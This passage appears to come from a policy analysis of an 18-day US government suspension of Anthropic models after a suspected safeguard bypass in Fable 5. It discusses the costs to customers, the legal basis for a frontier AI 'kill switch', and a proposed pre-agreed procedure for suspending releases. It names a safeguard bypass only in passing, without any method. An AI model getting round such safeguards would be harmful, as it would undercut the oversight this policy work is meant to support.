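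The suspension lasted 18 days and affected people who had no say in it. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, said it had hit customers in Britain as well as America and raised the issue of technological sovereignty, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). It also affected a competitor, OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

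NDTV Profit reports that critics said the suspension gave Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up. The suspension's 18 days are about 15% of a four-month lag, but Anthropic could continue its research during that time, so its technical lead did not necessarily shrink. Competitors also could not distill the two models while they were offline. The loss of customers and revenue is easier to establish than any effect on how fast capabilities spread.

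The legal basis was also uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that the directive fitted poorly with the meanings of "export" and "release" in export law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the directive as the start of a licensing system, in which developers need permission to release a frontier model. It also cited an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

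The government could act within three days of the release because it had authority over Anthropic and did not need anyone else's consent. Its action also depended on Anthropic controlling every copy of the model, so the letter would have achieved little if the company had published the weights on 9 June.

A procedure agreed in advance could have been almost as fast, with fewer drawbacks. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, so the Commerce Department could have sent it the suspected bypass on the first day and asked for a quick assessment. The procedure could have let the department suspend the affected functions during the assessment and required the department to tell other governments immediately. Anthropic itself said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.
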